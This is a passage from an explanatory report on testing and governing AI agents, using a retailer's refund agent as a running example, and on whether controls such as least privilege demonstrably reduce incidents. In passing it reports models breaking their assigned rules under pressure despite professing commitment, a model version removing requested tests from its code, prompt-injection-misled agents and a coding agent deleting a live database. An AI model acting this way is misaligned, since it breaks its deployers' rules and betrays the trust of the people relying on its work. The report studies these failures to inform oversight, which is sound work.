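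| Change | Example | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier releases a new version | All tests, then a staged rollout |
| Prompt | Someone rewrites the instructions to sound friendlier | Regression tests |
| Tool | The refund tool gains a field for a card number | New risk assessment and all tests |
| Business rule | The return window shrinks from 60 days to 30 | Corrected test answers, then regression tests |
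| Autonomy | The refund cap rises from $500 to $1,000 | New risk assessment |
| Nothing known | The share of refunds suddenly changes | Regression tests and a sample of emails |

Regression tests are a fixed set of cases that a team reruns after each change to check that nothing has got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the set from important tasks and past failures. It also recommends running the tests automatically after changes to the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results, and after major changes to the documents. The wording of the answers may vary, but the agent should not make new factual errors or leak more data.

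IMDA puts small prompt changes in its lightest review category. A light review is reasonable for paperwork but risky for testing, because deleting one sentence could remove the rule on opened headphones. Regression tests can be small enough to run after every change. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a company that uses fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions for routine checks. The paper recommends running the full set periodically and recalibrating the subset after major changes to the agent.

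### How a new model changes an agent

Replacing the model can change an agent's behaviour even if everything else stays the same. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same role, memories and rules, then pressed them to break the rules in workplace scenarios. Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. The difference between Gemma and GLM was statistically significant, and the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely so. DeepSeek and GLM did not clearly differ.

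Asking the models about their intentions would not have revealed this, because in every run the model expressed a strong commitment to the rules before the test began. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but had no clear effect on the other two models. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore have no effect on another.

These models came from different companies, so the study is more about switching suppliers than routine updates. But behaviour can also change between versions of one model. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) asked models to write code that included certain tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A company that relied on those tests would have had a serious problem after updating to Haiku 3.5, although that model was more capable overall than Haiku 3.

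A supplier can also change a model without the deployer doing anything. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control does not catch this and proposes suspending the agent until it passes its tests again. The retailer's staff would have to answer the emails in the meantime. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the retailer can keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

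An unannounced change by the supplier is hard to tell from ordinary variation in a model's output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and attributes this to a possible change in the supplier's infrastructure. But a single failure could just as well be chance.

Repeated runs can help to separate the two. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose running the same request many times and comparing how often each response occurs. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

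D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of response i before and after the change. Suppose the retailer sends the agent the same email 100 times each month. Last month the agent paid a refund 90 times and passed the email to staff 10 times, and this month the numbers are 78 and 22. The distance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12. With 100 runs each time, chance alone would usually produce a distance below about 0.10, so the retailer should investigate. If the retailer compares many emails, however, a few will exceed 0.10 by chance, so it should repeat the test on those before blaming the supplier.

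## Whether the controls reduce incidents

Testing and monitoring can show a company how well its own agent behaves, but not whether companies that adopt the frameworks have fewer incidents than those that don't. A search of surveys, vendors' and insurers' reports, incident databases, government evaluations and the frameworks' own case studies found no controlled comparison of the two groups. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products.

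Evidence for a control can come from a benchmark, from live use or from incident records. Suppose the retailer adds a filter for injected instructions. A benchmark might show that the filter catches 90% of its test attacks. Live use would show whether the refund agent pays fewer fraudulent refunds with the filter on. Incident records from many retailers would show whether those with the filter lose less money than those without it.

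Most published measurements of agent controls are benchmark results, and a good result doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. For example, a high-scoring filter on a retailer's refund agent may stop attacks that nobody sends to retailers, or staff may switch it off because it delays customers. A manager who trusts the filter may also raise the refund cap from $500 to $1,000, which would let the attacks that still succeed cost more.

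### Evidence from live use

In one of the few measurements from live use, Anthropic found fewer serious harmful actions in coding sessions run in auto mode than in those with manual approval. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The frameworks' own case studies offer little evidence that the controls reduce incidents. IMDA describes 14 projects at companies and public agencies, but none of the accounts includes a count of incidents before or after the controls. The reported results are mostly savings. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year, and the result reported for Cyber Sierra is the time its agent saved. Such savings are not evidence of fewer incidents, because an agent can save time and money while making more mistakes than the people it replaced.

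Some of these companies probably have better data than they have published. Dayos should be able to calculate an error rate from its regular audits, and Terminal 3 should be able to count from its logs how many payroll actions its hardware blocked. However, IMDA invites organisations to submit cases as examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose controls failed has little reason to submit one.

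ARC also lacks evidence that its recommended controls prevent failures. Khoo and colleagues support each risk in their draft register with a real example or an academic study, but this is only evidence that the failure can happen. They leave empirical validation of both risks and controls to future work.

Staged rollouts could provide some of the missing evidence. If GovTech drew lots to decide which agencies got a new safeguard for their coding agents first, it could compare error rates at those agencies with error rates at the agencies still waiting. The order would then not depend on how careful each agency was.

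### Surveys that relate controls to incidents

The most direct survey evidence linking a control to incidents concerns least privilege. Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access controls, reports that organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions had 4.5 times the incident rate of those that enforced least privilege. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* gives the rates as 76% and 17%. According to InfoQ (2026), the December 2025 survey covered 205 security and platform leaders at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. Of these, 59% had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related security incident.

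Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 59 percentage points between the two groups. If every organisation belonged to one group or the other, about 71% must have been over-privileged for the overall rate to be 59% (0.71 × 76% + 0.29 × 17%). That means roughly 146 organisations were over-privileged and 59 were not, and chance would very rarely produce such a large gap between groups of that size.

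But the groups may differ in how many agents they use. If every agent had a 5% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions, a company with four agents would have a 19% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.95⁴), and a company with 28 agents would have a 76% chance. If companies that grant broad access also tend to run many more agents, the number of agents could explain almost all of the difference between the groups. Hindsight may also contribute, because a security leader who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to describe the system's access as excessive.

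In Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had had an incident, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence itself is unlikely to have caused the difference. Confident companies may use AI more, or notice more of what goes wrong. The same explanations could apply to the survey's result on permissions, so that result also needs to be read with caution. But least privilege does have a clear way of preventing harm, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot make a wrong payment.

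Surveys also disagree about how common incidents are. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey that the security company Token Security commissioned, according to The Paypers. *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (NeuralTrust, 2026) comes from another vendor, and Howroyd (2026) describes its sample. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) summarises an annual study of data breaches.

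| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to an AI agent in the past year | 65% |
| Teleport | 205 security and platform leaders | An AI-related security incident, experienced or strongly suspected | 59% |
| NeuralTrust | More than 160 security leaders | At least one breach related to an AI agent | 20% |
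| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | An attack on AI models or applications | About 20% |

Part of the spread comes from the wording, since a breach is narrower than an incident and only Teleport's figure explicitly includes strong suspicions. But Cloud Security Alliance also reports a figure of 47% for security incidents involving an agent in the past year, apparently from its *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the vendor Zenity commissioned. This is 18 percentage points below the Token Security survey's figure for what seems to be nearly the same question. A company therefore cannot use any of these figures as a baseline for its own incident rate.

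### What IBM's breach data can show

In IBM's study, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. This figure means little without a baseline. Only 40% of all the organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data, so the baseline is about 60%.

These percentages allow a rough estimate. About 120 of the 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and about 10 of those had proper access controls. About 240 organisations in the whole study had such controls. This gives:

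| | AI-related breach | Other breaches only | Share with an AI-related breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 10 | 230 | 4% |
| No access controls on AI | 110 | 250 | 31% |

Organisations without access controls were about seven times as likely to have had an AI-related breach as those with them, a larger ratio than Teleport's 4.5. But the estimate assumes that "proper" controls in one figure means the same as any controls in the other. If some breached organisations had weak controls, they would count as lacking proper ones, and the difference in the table would be too large. Investigators may also judge controls more harshly after a breach.

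The study also includes only organisations that had some kind of data breach, between March 2025 and February 2026 according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Companies without a breach are missing, whether or not they had controls, so the table cannot show how much access controls reduce a typical company's risk.

Comparing years doesn't show whether access controls reduce breaches. According to Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, 13% of organisations in IBM's previous study had an AI-related breach, and 3% of those had proper access controls. A year later both figures were higher, at about 20% and 8%. Companies were also using more AI, so the increases don't show that access controls cause breaches.

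### What the records miss

A company can't calculate its incident rate without knowing how many agents it uses, and many companies don't know. In the survey for Token Security, 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. If a company records five incidents and believes it has 50 agents, it will calculate a rate of 10%. If it actually has 200 agents, the recorded incidents give a rate of 2.5%, but some incidents involving the other 150 have probably gone unnoticed.

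Companies can also blame an incident on the wrong cause. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. If the refund agent uses an employee's login and changes the wrong order, the retailer may record the error as a staff mistake.

Existing definitions of a security incident also leave out some harmful actions. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST in March. Anthropic and Microsoft both commented that the federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The refund agent has permission to pay refunds, so it can pay a wrong one without a break-in or a stolen password. A security team might never record the error, even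 though the customer or the retailer has lost money.

Better monitoring can increase the number of recorded incidents even when a control reduces the actual number. Suppose the retailer has 20 incidents a year and detects 30% of them, so it records six. It then adopts a framework that reduces actual incidents to 12 and raises the detection rate to 75%. The retailer now records nine incidents, 50% more than before, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%. For a fair comparison, it would have to look for incidents in the same way before and after adopting the framework, for example by checking a random sample of refunds each month.

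### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect individual cases, mostly from news reports, so they contain failures that somebody noticed and made public. The press is probably less likely to report a thousand wrong refunds of $50 than a coding agent that deletes a company's live database, even though the refunds may cost more.

Some entries in incident databases don't describe incidents. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), an entry in its AI monitor, covers a report on APIs, the connections through which programs exchange data. The report found that 32% of organisations had experienced an API-related breach. According to the entry, the article involves AI only indirectly and does not report a specific AI incident. Anyone counting entries to measure the growth of agent incidents would have to remove cases like this by hand.

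The databases are more useful for learning how failures happen. In the Replit case, the missing control was separation between development and live data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined reports of damaged files and found that weak user review was a frequent factor. IBM's analysis lists ordinary security problems among the frequent causes, including compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. Access limits and review therefore look like sensible priorities, but the cases don't show how many companies lacked the same controls and had no incident.

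Several organisations that wrote to NIST want shared records. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the CVE catalogue of software flaws. This would help companies fix known weaknesses, but it would not record how often each one caused harm. A database for evaluating controls would also need to record what the agent could access, which controls were on, how the company discovered the problem and roughly how many tasks the agent performs. News reports seldom include these details.

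### Cyber Essentials as a comparison

Cybersecurity has had longer to collect this kind of evidence. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations that apply five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection and prompt security updates. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the scheme to a government investigation of attacks on several large organisations. The investigators judged that one or more of the five controls would have stopped the attacks.

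Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a study by Such and colleagues (2015) that tested the scheme's controls directly and found that they mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities attackers could exploit from the internet. Like a benchmark result for an agent, this figure measures protection against known weaknesses rather than losses in practice.

Pye Tait Consulting evaluated the scheme for the British government by surveying 606 current or former users and 516 organisations that had never been certified. The evaluation asked users about their understanding, confidence and practices. It did not try to count successful attacks, which may be rare or absent at a given organisation and which victims may not want to disclose. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, which shows that they valued the scheme but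 not that it worked.

The two groups also differed in ways that could affect their risk. Certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. The scheme may have made them more aware, or organisations that were already more worried may have joined. Users also thought they would very likely have applied the controls without certification, though Pye Tait Consulting warns that they may be overconfident.

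Insurance data come closer to measuring incidents. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2022 data suggesting that certified organisations make 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim, a more recent figure from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. Comparing holders of the same policy strengthens the evidence because it removes differences in what the insurance covers.

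The 92% figure does not prove that the scheme helps, although a minister who cited it in a speech published by the UK government said that the government could now prove this. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified, so those that joined may be unusual. The free insurance is also limited to organisations with a turnover below £20 million, and neither the 92% figure nor the 80% figure comes with the number of claims behind it. Pye Tait Consulting more cautiously calls the 80% figure an indication that the scheme works. The controls probably do prevent incidents, because there is a plausible mechanism and certified companies would have to be far more careful than the rest for that alone to explain a gap of 80% or more. But the true effect could be much smaller than the difference in claims.

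### Insurance claims and individual controls

Insurers and brokers can also compare individual controls. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the broker Marsh McLennan, matched cyber insurance claims to clients' answers on a security questionnaire. According to Insurance Business, companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not.

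Other correlations are much weaker. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports these:

| Control | Difference in likelihood |
|---|---|
| Regular rehearsals of the response to a breach | 13% lower |
| Each additional 25% of computers with software that detects and responds to attacks | 10% lower |
| Login checks that resist phishing, compared with checks that don't | 9% lower |

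A company mainly uses a response plan after an attacker has got in, so it isn't obvious why companies that rehearse one have fewer breaches. Marsh suggests that planning also encourages better security habits, but well-run companies may both rehearse more and have fewer breaches. If good management alone can produce a difference of 13%, it could also produce the differences of 9% and 10%. The companies also assessed their own controls, and some may have overstated them.

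Controls may also make incidents smaller without preventing them. Adam's *ROI の定量化* ("Quantifying ROI") describes a study commissioned by the security company Sophos, in which organisations with a managed service that detects and responds to attacks made insurance claims worth 97.5% less on average than organisations that only had protection on their computers. Sophos sells such a service, and organisations that buy it may differ from the others in ways that also affect their claims. A spending cap should similarly limit the losses an agent can cause.

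### How far the comparison holds

The cybersecurity evidence is most relevant to deterministic controls on agents. User access limits in Cyber Essentials and least privilege for agents both remove unnecessary permissions, and an assessor can check both. If this reduces the harm from stolen passwords, it should also reduce the harm from a misled agent.

The comparison with Cyber Essentials is weaker for hallucination monitors and injection classifiers. Their performance depends on the model, the attacker and the documents, all of which can change within months. Cyber Essentials kept the same basic set of controls for a decade, so several years of insurance claims could be used to judge it, but claims data for an injection filter might relate to a model that nobody uses any more.

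Agents also do harm when nobody attacks them. Cyber Essentials addresses common attacks from the internet, and cyber insurance mainly covers the consequences of such attacks. The retailer would not claim for a $50 refund that its agent paid by mistake, even if such refunds added up to $5,000 a month. Insurance claims could therefore fall while ordinary errors rise.

### How many deployments a study would need

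Serious incidents are rare, which makes differences between companies hard to detect. Suppose 2% of agent deployments have an incident each year, and a framework reduces this to 1%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of deployments needed in each group is then approximately:

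n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study would need about 4,600 deployments in total, with 46 expected incidents in one group and 23 in the other. The required number of deployments depends heavily on how common incidents are and how much the framework reduces them.

| Incident rate without the framework | Rate with it | Deployments needed in each group |
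|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.74% (13% lower) | 43,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

If controls on agents have effects as small as the 13% in Marsh's data, a survey of a few hundred companies has almost no chance of detecting them. Under-reporting makes any effect harder to detect. If the true incident rates are 2% and 1% but companies notice only half of their incidents, the recorded rates are 1% and 0.5%, and a study needs about 4,700 deployments in each group to detect the difference.

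Deployments at the same company also share staff, suppliers and habits, so they are not independent. If each company contributes ten deployments and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, from 2,300 to about 3,350. Assigning the framework at random would remove the problem of careful companies choosing it, but few companies would let researchers decide whether they use basic safeguards.

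A single company can learn more by studying its frequent mistakes. The retailer could randomly send half of its 10,000 monthly emails through an extra check on refunds. If the check reduces wrong refunds from 1% of emails to 0.5%, the retailer needs about 4,700 emails in each group, so one month is enough. Staff would need to review every outcome without knowing which emails had the extra check. At three minutes per email and $30 an hour, the review would cost $15,000. If each wrong refund costs the retailer $50, the check would save $2,500 a month and cover the cost of the trial in six months, not counting the cost of running the check.

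This trial would produce good evidence about ordinary errors in live use, but not about a database leak that happens once in five years.

### Certification and insurance as sources of data

Insurers could collect evidence that a single company cannot. They know how many policies they have sold, they pay for the losses, and they can ask every client the same questions about controls. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect insurers to use any standard NIST publishes for agents when deciding whom to cover. Insurers would then have a reason to check whether clients who meet the standard make fewer claims.

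AIUC-1 is an early attempt to combine certification with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, introduced this standard for agents in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification includes an audit of controls and technical tests of the agent. The company also arranges insurance against agents' failures, so in principle it could compare each agent's test results with later insurance claims involving that agent.

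The standard is too new to have a long claims record. Even with a longer record, an insurer that covers only certified agents would have no claims from uncertified ones for comparison. Cyber Essentials avoided this problem because some uncertified organisations held the same policy. An insurer of agents could compare clients that barely passed the tests with those that passed easily, or record incidents before and after a client added a control.

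Insurers would also need to measure how much work each agent does. An agent that handles 10,000 emails a month has far more chances to fail than one that handles 100, so claims per policy would make the busy agent look worse even if it were safer. Claims per 10,000 tasks would be a fairer measure than claims per policy. Clients would have to report losses too small to claim, and they may hesitate if they expect a higher premium.
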